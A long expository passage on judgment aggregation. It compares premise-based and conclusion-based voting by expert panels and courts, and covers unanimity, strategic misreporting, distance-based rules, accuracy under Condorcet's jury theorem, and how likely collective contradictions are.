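The most serious objection to the premise-based procedure is that it can overrule a unanimous panel, as it did with the three workers. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, gives a legal example. A defendant owes damages if he had a duty to take care, behaved negligently, and caused damage by his negligence. Three judges vote as follows:

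| | Duty of care? | Negligent? | Caused the damage? | Damages due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the court votes on the premises, it awards damages that none of its judges believes the defendant owes. Defenders of the procedure can accept that giving reasons sometimes means overruling a majority. Nehring thinks overruling everyone is much harder to justify, at least when the members are deciding about their own interests. The court also can't reply that it knows more than any single judge, because he assumes that the judges have already shared everything they know and still disagree.

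For conjunctive arguments, a higher threshold ensures that the panel never accepts a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose the panel accepts each of *k* premises only if more than a share 1 − 1/*k* of its members do. If every premise passes, fewer than one member in *k* rejects each one, so at least one member accepts them all and therefore accepts the conclusion. The threshold is two thirds for three premises and five sixths for six. The drawback is that a premise with 80% support would fail in an argument with six premises.

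For many other arguments, no threshold helps. Suppose three reviewers fund a project if it meets at least two of four criteria. All three think it is original, and each credits it with a different second strength, so they all want to fund it. But when they vote on each criterion separately, only originality passes, and the project fails. Nehring proved that when there are four or more criteria and the number required is more than one but fewer than all, any non-dictatorial rule that decides each criterion separately sometimes overrules a unanimous panel.

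Assigning premises to specialists creates the same risk. In the distributed premise-based procedure, as List calls it in *Collective Wisdom*, members vote only on the premises in their own field. Suppose a toxicologist and an engineer assess whether a factory endangers its neighbours. The engineer alone decides whether the factory leaks a chemical, and the toxicologist alone decides whether the chemical is harmful at that dose. The engineer believes that the factory leaks the chemical but that the chemical is harmless, while the toxicologist believes that the chemical is harmful but that the factory does not leak it. The panel therefore concludes that the factory endangers its neighbours, although neither member believes it does.

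Nehring shows that a panel can overrule its members' unanimous view on the conclusion whenever separate groups of experts decide different premises. This can also happen when everyone votes on every premise but better-informed members get extra weight on their own subjects. A rule that treats acceptance and rejection alike can prevent it only by weighing votes in effectively the same way on every premise. A panel that uses specialised knowledge in either of these ways therefore risks overruling a unanimous view.

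### How much unanimity is worth

Unanimity can be spurious, as in the case of the three workers, so Mongin (2008) proposes in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation* that a group respect it only on elementary propositions. Majority voting on the premises always respects unanimity of this kind, since a premise that everyone accepts will pass.

Mongin also shows how restrictive the stronger requirement is. Suppose a panel of *n* members must follow unanimous opinion on every statement of the form "at least one of these *n* claims is true", and that its judgments differ from each member's on at least one claim. For each member, we can then pick a claim that she accepts and the panel rejects. All the members agree that at least one of these claims is true, because each of them accepts one. The panel must therefore agree too, but it has rejected every claim on the list, so it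 contradicts itself. To avoid this, the panel must adopt the complete views of one of its members, though perhaps a different one each time. Mongin finds the requirement hard to defend because it leads so close to dictatorship.

This argument weakens the case for always following unanimity, but it does not show when a group may ignore a unanimous view. To address this, Nehring distinguishes decisions in which the members have a shared self-interest from those for which they have a shared responsibility. Suppose two partners both expect an investment to lose money, each for a different reason. It is their own money, so telling them that their votes on the premises commit them to investing would be paternalistic. But if they are trustees managing a child's fund, their preferences don't matter in themselves, and their opinions matter only as evidence about what would be best for the child.

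Nehring argues that, in that role, a unanimous rejection adds nothing to the judgments behind it, provided that the premises are independent and cover everything the members know about the conclusion. In the damages case, suppose that one judge rejected all three premises and the other two accepted all three. Every premise would still pass by two votes to one, but now most of the court would favour damages. If the premises are unrelated, Nehring sees no reason why it should matter whether the three rejections come from one judge or from three. He admits the odd consequence that each of the two trustees, deciding alone, would be right to decline an investment that they would be right to make together.

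An expert panel usually has a shared responsibility, so Nehring's argument would allow it to adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the premises contain everything the members know. An expert may doubt a forecast because similar forecasts have failed before, and then reject whichever premise looks weakest. If her colleagues do the same with different premises, the votes on the premises won't show that they all share the doubt. Their unanimous rejection of the conclusion is then evidence against it, and the panel has good reason to ask why they rejected it before publishing it.

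### Merging and splitting premises

The result of a premise-based vote also depends on how someone has divided the argument. In the damages case, the court could combine the questions about duty and negligence and ask whether the defendant negligently failed in a duty of care. A judge who answers yes must accept both of the original premises, and only Judge 1 does:

| | Negligently failed in a duty of care? | Caused the damage? | Damages due? |
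|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | no | yes | no |

The defendant now owes nothing, although no judge has changed her mind and the legal rule is the same. Merging either of the other two pairs of premises has the same effect.

In a conjunctive argument, merging premises can turn a yes on the conclusion into a no, but never the reverse. Members accept a merged premise only if they accept all its parts, so it cannot have more support than its least popular part. Splitting a premise can turn a no into a yes. Merging all the premises into one amounts to voting on the conclusion, so the conclusion-based procedure is the premise-based procedure with a single premise.

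Splitting a premise in two can have a large effect if its opponents disagree about which part is wrong. Suppose a share *s* of a panel accepts the premise. If half of the opponents reject only the first part and the other half reject only the second, each part has the support of (1 + *s*)/2 of the panel, which is a majority whenever *s* is above zero. A premise with 20% support, for example, becomes two premises with 60% support each, and both pass. If all the opponents reject the same part, that part keeps its 20% support and splitting makes no difference.

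In a disjunctive argument the direction is reversed, because merging two reasons for the conclusion into one premise adds their supporters together. For example, all three biologists on a panel may expect a fish stock to collapse, but one blames overfishing, one warming water and one disease. No cause has a majority, so the panel doesn't predict a collapse if it votes on each cause separately. If the ballot instead lists "overfishing" and "warming water or disease", the second option passes by two votes to one, and the panel predicts a collapse.

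Logic alone does not determine which division is correct. Mongin would have groups vote on elementary propositions, which his formal language does not break down further. But he points out that a richer language would break some of them down, and that no language is the richest possible. For example, "the defendant was negligent" may be elementary in one language, while a richer one separates what the defendant knew from what a careful person would have done.

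In court, legal doctrine determines how a question is divided into premises, so no judge can easily change the division to suit the case at hand. On most other panels, the premises are chosen by the chair, the staff who draft the questionnaire or whoever wrote the argument under review. List warns that people who control the choice of premises may be able to steer the outcome. They can do this without intending to. For example, a writer who sets out her reasoning in many small steps for clarity also makes each step more likely to pass.

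A panel can limit this influence by fixing its premises before anyone knows how the members will vote. It can also publish every member's complete answers, so that readers can merge premises and see whether the verdict changes. Readers cannot test the effect of splitting a premise, because nobody has voted on the smaller parts.

### Misreporting a premise

The premise-based procedure can give members a reason to vote insincerely. In an example List discusses, a university committee grants tenure only to candidates who excel at both teaching and research. One member thinks the candidate excels at both, another only at teaching, and the third only at research. If they vote sincerely on the premises, each premise passes two to one and the candidate gets tenure.

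The member who admires only the candidate's teaching thinks tenure is the wrong result. She can block it by voting that the teaching is not excellent either, which defeats that premise. The member who admires only the research can do the same with the premise about research. If both do so, the committee rejects tenure and finds neither the teaching nor the research excellent, although a majority sincerely believes that each is. The committee can still publish consistent reasons, but they are not the reasons that sincere votes would have produced.

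List finds the same incentives in a historical case from the political theorist Jon Elster. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly debated whether to have two legislative chambers. In simplified terms, the argument for two chambers was that the regime needed stability and that a second chamber would provide it. The Assembly had three groups of roughly equal size. The moderates accepted both premises. The reactionaries thought a second chamber would bring stability but did not want a stable regime. The radicals wanted stability but thought a second chamber would undermine it.

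The Assembly voted on the conclusion and rejected the second chamber. Sincere votes on the premises would have led to its approval. But the reactionaries could have prevented that by denying that a second chamber would bring stability, and the radicals could have done so by denying that stability was desirable.

In a conjunctive argument, only opponents of the conclusion can gain by misreporting. Supporters already accept every premise, so voting sincerely serves them best. In a disjunctive argument, supporters can gain instead. For instance, each of the three biologists could vote for a cause she does not believe in to make sure the panel predicts a collapse.

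List calls a procedure manipulable if a member can sometimes make the group's judgment on a proposition match her own by misreporting her views. He and Dietrich proved that some manipulation is unavoidable for conjunctive and disjunctive arguments if the group votes on the premises as well as the conclusion. The theorem applies to any procedure that handles every combination of consistent judgments, respects unanimity, counts members equally, and answers every question consistently.

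The conclusion-based procedure avoids this result because it leaves the premises undecided. In a single yes-or-no vote, a member can do no better than to vote honestly. Endriss and colleagues describe the general pattern, also due to Dietrich and List. If members want the group's judgments to be as close as possible to their own, they have no reason to misreport if and only if the rule decides each proposition separately and never counts extra support against a proposition. Majority voting on every proposition meets both conditions, but it can produce contradictions.

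How much manipulation to expect depends on what members care about. Dietrich and List call members *outcome-oriented* if they care most about the conclusion and *reason-oriented* if they care most about the premises. Outcome-oriented members have an incentive to accept every premise if they accept the conclusion and to reject every premise if they don't. If they all do this, each premise gets exactly as many votes as the conclusion would have had, so the two procedures give the same verdict however the argument is divided into premises. Reason-oriented members vote sincerely on the premises, so the two procedures can still give different verdicts.

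If the same members reject every premise, they may be voting strategically. They could equally be sceptical about everything, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

List suggests that open discussion could discourage misreporting. Someone who defends a view she does not hold risks being found out by her colleagues, and discussion may lead members to think more about the group's interests. He treats the idea that discussion makes members more reason-oriented as speculative. Scientific advisers have professional reputations at stake on each premise, which should also discourage misreporting. The incentive to misreport is strongest when a panel's conclusion will trigger a policy that some members strongly support or oppose.

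Computational complexity gives the premise-based procedure only limited protection against misreporting. Endriss and colleagues proved that deciding whether a member can gain by misreporting under this procedure is *NP-complete*, so no efficient method works in every case unless P equals NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. But their proof relies on complicated conclusions. When a conclusion simply requires every premise to be true, a member who opposes it only has to vote no on every premise.

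### Choosing the nearest consistent judgments

*Distance-based rules* choose the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' own. They avoid contradictions without giving priority to either the premises or the conclusion. Endriss and colleagues measure the distance between two sets by counting the propositions on which they differ, and add up the distances to all the members' sets. If the majority judgments are consistent, the rule returns them.

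The contract case has four consistent sets of findings:

| Possible findings of the court | Distance to Judge 1 | Distance to Judge 2 | Distance to Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, breached, liable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Valid, not breached, not liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Not valid, breached, not liable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not valid, not breached, not liable | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The rule excludes only the set that no judge holds. The other three tie, and they differ on whether the defendant is liable, so the court needs another rule to break the tie. If the court follows the majority on liability, it still has to choose between denying the contract and denying the breach.

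Larger panels can avoid the tie. If each member accepts both premises, only the first, or only the second, and the majority judgments conflict, the distance-based rule adopts the views of the largest of these three groups. On a panel of seven, if three members accept both premises, two accept only the first, and two accept only the second, the panel accepts the conclusion even though four members reject it. If one of the three who accept both premises accepted only one instead, the panel would reject the conclusion.

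The rule does better in the damages case. Adopting any one judge's views gives a total distance of 4, whereas awarding damages gives 6, so the court refuses damages, as all the judges would. However, it must overrule a majority on one premise, and the tie does not determine which one.

Distance-based rules depend as much as the premise-based procedure does on what counts as one question on the agenda. If the court in the contract case lists liability twice in different words, that question counts double. The total for finding the defendant liable rises to 6, while the totals for the views of Judges 1 and 2 rise only to 5, so the defendant wins. If the court instead lists each premise twice, the total is 6 for liability and 7 for the view of either judge, so the plaintiff wins.

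The distance-based rule can require a lot of computation. Endriss and colleagues show that a computer can work out the result of the premise-based procedure quickly, at least when the premises are the elementary propositions from which the rest of the agenda is built. Finding the result of the distance-based rule is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and in the worst case the number of sets to compare doubles with each additional independent premise. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, does not find this discouraging, because computer scientists have found workable methods for many other hard problems in logic. The computation is also not an obstacle for most expert panels. Six independent premises that settle the conclusion allow only 64 consistent sets, and twenty allow about a million, which an ordinary computer can check in moments.

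## Which procedure is more often right

When a panel judges a matter of fact, the two procedures can be compared by how often each gets the right answer. Voting on the premises is usually more accurate, and its advantage is largest for big panels and long arguments. Voting on the conclusion can be better on a small panel of weak judges, or when accepting a false conclusion is much worse than rejecting a true one. These findings depend on strong assumptions about how experts make mistakes, and some of the results change when those assumptions fail.

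### Condorcet's jury theorem

The comparison starts from a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that an odd number of people, *n*, judge whether a proposition is true, and that each is right with the same probability *p*, above 0.5 but below 1, independently of the others. If *n* is at least three, a majority is more likely to be right than any one person, and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as *n* grows.

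A majority is right when at least (*n* + 1)/2 members are right. The probability of this is

Maj(*p*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *i* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members out of *n*. For three people who are each right 60% of the time, it comes to 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65%. It rises to 75% for eleven people and 98% for 101. If *p* is below 0.5, the theorem works in reverse, and a large majority is almost certain to be wrong.

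### Applying the theorem to two premises

In *Democracy and Argument*, the philosophers Bovens and Rabinowicz applied the theorem to a tenure committee. A candidate deserves tenure if her teaching and her research are both good enough. Each of the *n* members judges each premise correctly with probability *p*, the member's competence. Each premise is true with the same prior probability *q*. The premises are independent of each other, and a member's mistake on one is independent of her judgment of the other and of her colleagues' judgments.

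The probability of reaching the right conclusion depends on how many of the premises are true:

| True premises | Probability | Premise-based procedure is right | Conclusion-based procedure is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | *q*² | Maj(*p*)² | Maj(*p*²) |
| Exactly one | 2*q*(1 − *q*) | 1 − Maj(*p*)(1 − Maj(*p*)) | Maj(1 − *p*(1 − *p*)) |
| Neither | (1 − *q*)² | 1 − (1 − Maj(*p*))² | Maj(1 − (1 − *p*)²) |

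In the row with exactly one true premise, the candidate should not get tenure. A premise-based vote gives it to her only if the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one. An individual member makes that combination of judgments with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and otherwise votes correctly on tenure. The conclusion-based procedure takes a majority of these individual votes. A procedure's overall accuracy is the sum of its entries across the rows, each multiplied by the probability of that row.

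With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, the formulas give these figures for a panel of three and a panel of 101:

| True premises | Share of cases | 3 members, premises | 3 members, conclusion | 101 members, premises | 101 members, conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 42% | 30% | 96% | 0.2% |
| Exactly one | 50% | 77% | 85% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Neither | 25% | 88% | 93% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
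| Overall | 100% | 71% | 73% | 98% | 75% |

The small panel is right slightly more often when it votes on the conclusion, while the large one is right much more often when it votes on the premises. With this competence and prior, the premise-based procedure becomes the more accurate one once the panel has eleven members.

### Why a small panel gains from errors that cancel

A member can correctly reject a false conclusion even if she has misjudged the premises. Suppose the candidate is a good researcher but a poor teacher. A member who thinks the reverse is wrong on both premises but still correctly votes against tenure. For this candidate, a member who judges each premise correctly 60% of the time votes correctly 76% of the time. She is right about both premises in 36% of cases, and in another 40% she is right about tenure despite at least one mistake.

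Voting on the conclusion lets the panel benefit from these lucky mistakes. If the panel votes on the premises, the majority corrects some mistakes before anyone draws a conclusion, so fewer are left to cancel out. But on a panel of three, the majority is right about a given premise only 65% of the time, so it corrects too few mistakes to make up for the ones that would have canceled out.

Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the conclusion-based procedure does best when the panel is small, its members are not very competent, and the premises are unlikely to be true. The last condition matters because mistakes about the premises can lead to the right answer only when the conclusion is false.

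The conclusion is false in 75% of cases, so a dean who always refused tenure would be right 75% of the time, more often than the three-member panel under either procedure. The 101-member panel that votes on the conclusion is also right 75% of the time, because it almost always refuses tenure.

### Being right for the right reasons

A panel that has to explain its verdict may also want to be right about the premises. The premise-based procedure gets both premises right with probability Maj(*p*)². For the conclusion-based procedure, the closest equivalent is a majority of members each judging both premises correctly, which has probability Maj(*p*²).

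By this standard, the premise-based procedure always does better. If more than half the members are right about both premises, then a majority is right about each. But a majority can be right about each premise even when few members are right about both. If each member has a 60% chance of being right about each premise, a three-member panel is right for the right reasons 42% of the time when it votes on the premises and 30% when it votes on the conclusion. For 101 members, the figures are 96% and 0.2%.

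Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalised the model and found that, under some reasonable constraints, a premise-based procedure is better than any other at getting both the decision and its reasons right. They also point out that such a procedure is not always easy to put into practice.

How much the reasons matter depends partly on what counts as knowledge. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that if a group has knowledge only when it holds a true belief for the right reasons, the premise-based procedure is the better source of it. On another view, knowledge is a true belief that comes from a reliable method, so a small panel could sometimes gain more knowledge by voting on the conclusion, even if its members' reasons were bad.

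### What happens in a long argument

The conclusion-based procedure has much more trouble with long arguments. Suppose all *k* premises of a conjunctive argument are true. A member accepts the conclusion only if she judges every premise correctly, which happens with probability *p*ᵏ. On a large panel, the share of members who accept the conclusion will be very close to *p*ᵏ. The panel therefore reaches the right conclusion only if

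*p*ᵏ > 0.5, or equivalently *p* > 0.5^(1/*k*).

If it votes on the premises, a large panel needs only *p* > 0.5, however many premises there are. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, proved the result for two premises, where the threshold for a vote on the conclusion is about 0.71. It rises quickly as the argument gets longer:

| Number of premises | Competence needed for a large panel to accept a true conclusion | Share of members who accept it if competence is 85% |
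|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 72% |
| 3 | 79% | 61% |
| 4 | 84% | 52% |
| 6 | 89% | 38% |
| 10 | 93% | 20% |

If a panel's members are each 85% reliable on each of six premises, all of them true, the average member makes about one mistake, and one mistake is enough to make her reject the conclusion. Only 38% of members accept the conclusion, although about 85% accept each premise. With eleven members, the panel accepts the conclusion about 98% of the time if it votes on the premises and 20% if it votes on the conclusion. Adding members makes the vote on the conclusion less reliable, and with 101 members it accepts the true conclusion less than 1% of the time.

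A rejection by such a panel is therefore weak evidence that the conclusion is false. An eleven-member panel that votes on the conclusion rejects it 80% of the time if all six premises are true, and almost always if any of them is false. Someone who gave the conclusion a 50% chance before the vote should lower that only to about 44% after a rejection. An acceptance would be very strong evidence that the conclusion is true, because the panel would almost never accept a false one.

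How much this bias affects overall accuracy depends on how plausible the premises were to begin with. When members' competence is above 50% but below the threshold, a large panel voting on the conclusion always rejects it, so the panel is right exactly when the conclusion is false. With six independent premises, each true with probability *q*, the conclusion is false with probability 1 − *q*⁶. If *q* is 50%, the panel is right 98% of the time, even though it would also reject a true conclusion. If *q* is 90%, it is right only 47% of the time. The second case is more relevant because people who put forward a six-premise argument usually choose premises that seem likely.

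A small panel that votes on the premises can also fail on a long argument, because it needs a correct majority on every premise. Three members with 85% competence reach the true conclusion of a six-premise argument 69% of the time by voting on the premises, which is still much better than 32% by voting on the conclusion.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accepting a false conclusion and rejecting a true one are often not equally bad, although they have counted as equal so far. A court may think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, while a panel assessing a possible disaster may think it worse to miss a real danger. The conclusion-based procedure never accepts a conjunctive conclusion that the premise-based procedure rejects, so it makes fewer false acceptances and more false rejections.

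Alabert and Farré (2021), in *The doctrinal paradox*, worked out the trade-off for two premises. They give a weight *w* to the probability of a false acceptance and 1 − *w* to the probability of a false rejection, and look for the procedure with the lowest weighted sum. Their model has no prior probabilities. For false acceptances, they use the worst case, in which one premise is true and the other false. Their results for eleven members include:

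| Competence | True conclusion accepted (premises / conclusion) | False conclusion accepted (premises / conclusion) | Voting on the conclusion is better if false acceptance weighs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% / 17% | 18.6% / 2.8% | 2.6 times as much |
| 75% | 93% / 66% | 3.3% / 0.8% | 11 times as much |
| 90% | 99.9% / 99.1% | 0.03% / 0.02% | 64 times as much |

Voting on the conclusion can therefore be better only if the experts are weak or one type of error is much worse than the other. If the two errors are equally bad, or false rejections are worse, the premise-based procedure is better at every panel size and every level of competence above 50%.

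The three-member panel did better by voting on the conclusion, contrary to this result, because of its prior. In that example the conclusion was false three times as often as it was true, so the panel had three times as many opportunities for a false acceptance as for a false rejection. Alabert and Farré's equal weights don't account for how often each situation occurs. In practice, the weight should reflect both the relative harm of the two errors and the odds that the conclusion is false. For three members with 60% competence, voting on the conclusion becomes better once this combined factor exceeds 1.5.

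A rule intermediate between the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures can be better than both. Alabert and Farré's "path-based" rule accepts the conclusion if the members who accept both premises outnumber those who reject the first premise and also outnumber those who reject the second. With eleven members of 60% competence, it is the best of the three rules when a false acceptance is counted as about 2.3 to 4.6 times as bad as a false rejection.

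Raising the experts' competence helps far more than adding experts. For the premise-based procedure to accept a true two-premise conclusion at least 95% of the time, a panel needs 95 members with 60% competence, 23 with 70%, or nine with 80%.

### Looking for the best possible rule

In *Optimal Decision Rules for the Discursive Dilemma*, Alabert, Farré and Montes (2023) considered every rule for two premises that treats the premises alike and never counts extra support for a premise against the conclusion. When errors are weighted equally, the premise-based procedure is the best of these rules if competence is at least two thirds, whatever the size of the panel. The conclusion-based procedure is never the best, however the errors are weighted.

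Comparing two sets of ballots shows why. In the contract case, one judge accepts both premises and each of the others accepts a different one. In a second, hypothetical court, two judges accept both premises and the third rejects both. Each premise gets two votes out of three in both courts, so if mistakes are independent, the two sets of ballots are equally good evidence that the premises are true. But a conclusion-based vote clears the defendant in the first court and finds him liable in the second, because it depends on how the votes are grouped by judge, which carries no information in this model.

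When competence is below two thirds, the best rule can be one that few real panels would want to follow. On a three-member panel with 60% competence, it accepts the conclusion if one premise has three votes and the other has only one. This happens partly because the model assumes that at most one premise is false.

Hartmann and colleagues approached the problem through distance-based rules, which choose the consistent judgments closest to the members' own. They vary the weight *t* that the rule gives to votes on the conclusion, compared with votes on a premise. At *t* = 0 the rule is the premise-based procedure, and as *t* grows without limit it becomes the conclusion-based procedure. For any *t* in between, the panel accepts the conclusion if, for every premise,

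(votes for the premise − votes against it) + *t* × (votes for the conclusion − votes against it) > 0.

A comfortable majority for each premise can therefore outweigh a narrow majority against the conclusion. When *t* = 1 and there are two premises, a large panel needs a competence of about 0.62 to accept a true conclusion, compared with 0.5 under the premise-based procedure and 0.71 under the conclusion-based one. With six premises, the threshold is about 0.78, so the panel with 85% competence would accept the conclusion under this rule.

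Simulations with two premises agree with Bovens and Rabinowicz's results. Giving weight to votes on the conclusion helps small panels of weak judges, but otherwise it makes little difference or does harm. In an example with eleven members and *p* = *q* = 0.7, the panel did best by giving the conclusion no weight, even when false acceptance was penalized more heavily.

They then compared these rules with the best that an outside decision-maker could do if she knew both *p* and *q*. She would use Bayes' rule to work out how likely the conclusion is, given all the votes. With independent premises, the odds that a particular premise is true are

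*q*/(1 − *q*) × (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵈ,

where *d* is the number of votes for the premise minus the number against. Converting the odds for each premise into a probability and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the conclusion.

The calculation shows that the size of each majority matters, which a simple majority vote ignores. If *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6, a vote of six to five makes a premise only 60% likely. Two such votes make the conclusion 36% likely, so the decision-maker should reject it, even though both premises passed. If both votes are seven to four, each premise is 77% likely and the conclusion 60% likely, so she should accept it. *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2004) also considers a version of the premise-based procedure that takes the size of each majority into account.

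For a panel of three with the same *p* and *q*, the decision-maker should accept the conclusion only if all three judges accept both premises. She is then right 75.4% of the time, barely more often than if she always rejected it. Three judges who are right only 60% of the time don't provide enough information for any rule to do well.

On larger panels, the premise-based procedure can come close to the optimum. Hartmann and colleagues found almost no gap between the two for eleven members when *q* = 0.7. They also found that a decision-maker who overestimates the panel's competence follows the majority on each premise and does at least as well as the premise-based procedure. If she underestimates it, she gives too little weight to good evidence, and her conclusions can become very unreliable. Hartmann and colleagues infer that overrating an advisory panel is safer than underrating it, but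 this assumes that members err independently.

### When experts share the same mistakes

Experts read the same papers, learn from the same teachers and listen to one another. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the jury theorem still holds if the influence of opinion leaders is not too strong. But if the available evidence is misleading, adding experts who rely on it won't help.

Suppose that for each of six premises, there is a 10% chance that the evidence misleads the whole panel. Otherwise, each member is right about 94% of the time, which keeps her overall competence at 85%. If all six premises are true, the chance that the evidence misleads nobody on any of them is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so a large panel accepts the conclusion 53% of the time under either procedure.

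With independent mistakes, the large panel would almost always have accepted a true conclusion by voting on the premises and almost never by voting on the conclusion. Shared mistakes therefore make the premise-based procedure less reliable and, when the conclusion is true, make the conclusion-based procedure more reliable. This improvement occurs because members make fewer individual mistakes, so more of them get every premise right when the evidence is good. When the conclusion is false, shared mistakes make both procedures less reliable. If five premises are true and one is false, either procedure accepts the false conclusion about 6% of the time, compared with almost never when mistakes are independent.

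### When mistakes on different premises go together

A member who is wrong about one premise may be more likely to be wrong about the others, perhaps because she is sceptical about the whole subject. This has little effect on a large panel that votes on the premises, since each premise keeps the same support. But it can reverse the vote on the conclusion. If competence is 85% and the same members make all the mistakes, 85% of the panel accepts a true six-premise conclusion, compared with 38% if mistakes are independent. If the mistakes are spread out so that nobody makes more than one, only 10% accept it. Correlation between mistakes can therefore make the conclusion-based procedure either more or less reliable.

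Hartmann and colleagues mention that members may instead reason backwards from the conclusion to the premises. If members share a well-founded doubt about the conclusion but each rejects a different premise, the panel can still accept every premise, as in the earlier example of the doubtful forecast. The conclusion-based procedure then gives the right answer and the premise-based procedure gives the wrong one.

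The premises can also be linked, so that if one is true the other probably is too. Such a link favours the premise-based procedure when it makes the conclusion more likely to be true, because there are then fewer cases in which mistakes can cancel. If the two premises are either both true or both false, with equal probability, the three-member panel with 60% competence is right 65% of the time when it votes on the premises and 61% when it votes on the conclusion. When the premises were independent, voting on the conclusion was right more often. In Hartmann and colleagues' simulations with seven members, the effect of such links was modest once they allowed for changes in how likely each premise was.

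### When one premise is much harder than the others

Real arguments often combine several easy premises with one that experts find very difficult. When a large panel votes on the conclusion, its accuracy depends on the product of the experts' competences on all the premises, whereas voting on the premises requires a competence above 50% on each one.

Suppose members are 95% reliable on five premises and 60% reliable on the sixth, and all six are true. On average, only 46% of members will then accept the conclusion, so a large panel gets the wrong answer if it votes on the conclusion and the right one if it votes on the premises. A panel of eleven accepts the conclusion 75% of the time if it votes on the premises and 40% of the time if it votes on the conclusion.

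Unequal difficulty makes both procedures less accurate. If the same panel were equally competent on all six premises, with the same average of 89%, the premise-based procedure would be right more than 99% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 51%. The premise-based procedure loses more accuracy when difficulty is unequal, because it then depends almost entirely on the hard premise, but it remains well ahead. Voting on each premise also reveals where extra expertise would help most, unlike voting on the conclusion.

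### When most experts are wrong about a premise

Alabert and colleagues leave out competence below 50%, because one could reverse the opinions of a panel that was usually wrong. That works only if someone knows this about the panel. Experts can also be good at recognising when a premise is true but bad at noticing when it is false, for example because it is a popular assumption that few of them have examined. Alabert and Farré allow for this by letting competence depend on whether the premise is true.

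If all the premises are true but most members reject one of them, both procedures wrongly reject the conclusion on a large panel. The panel votes that premise down, and the conclusion can't get more votes than the premise does.

The two procedures can give different answers when most members fail to notice that a premise is false. Suppose members are 95% reliable on each of six premises, except that only 40% of them notice if one particular premise is false. When all six premises are true, about 74% of members accept the conclusion, and a large panel gets the right answer under either procedure. When only that particular premise is false, 60% of members still accept it, so it passes along with the other five, and the premise-based procedure leads to a false conclusion. But occasional mistakes on the other premises reduce support for the conclusion to 46%, so a large panel that votes on the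 conclusion correctly rejects it. If fewer than about 35% of members noticed that the premise was false, a majority would accept the conclusion as well.

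## How often the contradiction occurs in theory, in real panels and in experiments

A contradiction between a group's judgments on the premises and its judgment on the conclusion can be almost impossible or almost certain, depending on how opinions vary within the group. Legal scholars have found a modest number of real cases, many of them in the US Supreme Court. Few groups record votes on premises, so other cases may have gone unnoticed. When experimenters asked people how to resolve such a contradiction, the answers changed with the wording of the question.

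### The odds when members judge independently

In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002), List calculated how likely the contradiction is in a simple model. He published the model in 2005 in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*. It has two premises, and each member accepts both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Members form their views independently, and the probability of each view is the same for every member.

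On a panel of three, a contradiction requires one member who accepts both premises, one who accepts only the first and one who accepts only the second. There are six ways to assign these views to three people, so if all four views are equally likely, the probability is 6 × 0.25³, or about 9%. List's figures for this and other cases include:

| Probability of accepting both / only the first / only the second / neither | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,501 members |
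|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% / 25% / 25% / 24% | 10% | 24% | 34% | 61% |
| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 12% | 36% | 58% | 78% |
| 51% / 20% / 20% / 9% | 12% | 34% | 42% | 22% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13% | 30% | 16% | 0.01% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 22% | 62% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

In the top row, a large group accepts each premise half the time, so it accepts both a quarter of the time. It almost never accepts the conclusion, because on average only a quarter of its members support it.

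The other rows depend on the law of large numbers. As a group grows, the share of members who hold a view approaches the probability that any one member holds it. List proved that the probability of a contradiction tends to 1 if each member is more than 50% likely to accept each premise but less than 50% likely to accept both. It tends to 0 if each member is more than 50% likely to reject one of the premises, or more than 50% likely to accept both.

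A tiny change in opinion can therefore reverse the long-run result. The rows that start with 49% and 51% are almost identical, but with 1,501 people the chance of a contradiction is 78% in one and 22% in the other. On a panel of eleven, the two chances differ by only two percentage points, and a contradiction is fairly common in all six examples.

### What more premises do

For longer arguments, the calculation is simple if each member accepts each of *k* premises with the same probability *s*, independently of her other judgments. The conclusion can win a majority only if every premise does. The probability of a contradiction is therefore the probability that every premise passes minus the probability that the conclusion does:

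Maj(*s*)ᵏ − Maj(*s*ᵏ),

where Maj is the majority formula from Condorcet's theorem. If *s* is 80%, this gives:

| Number of premises | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 20% | 43% | 40% |
| 6 | 35% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 30% | 89% | nearly 100% |

With two premises, 64% of members accept the conclusion on average, so a large panel almost always accepts it too. The average falls to 51% with three premises and 26% with six. A panel of eleven that finds each of six premises fairly convincing will contradict itself about nine times in ten. On a panel of three, the risk eventually falls as the argument gets longer, because the majority becomes more likely to reject at least one premise.

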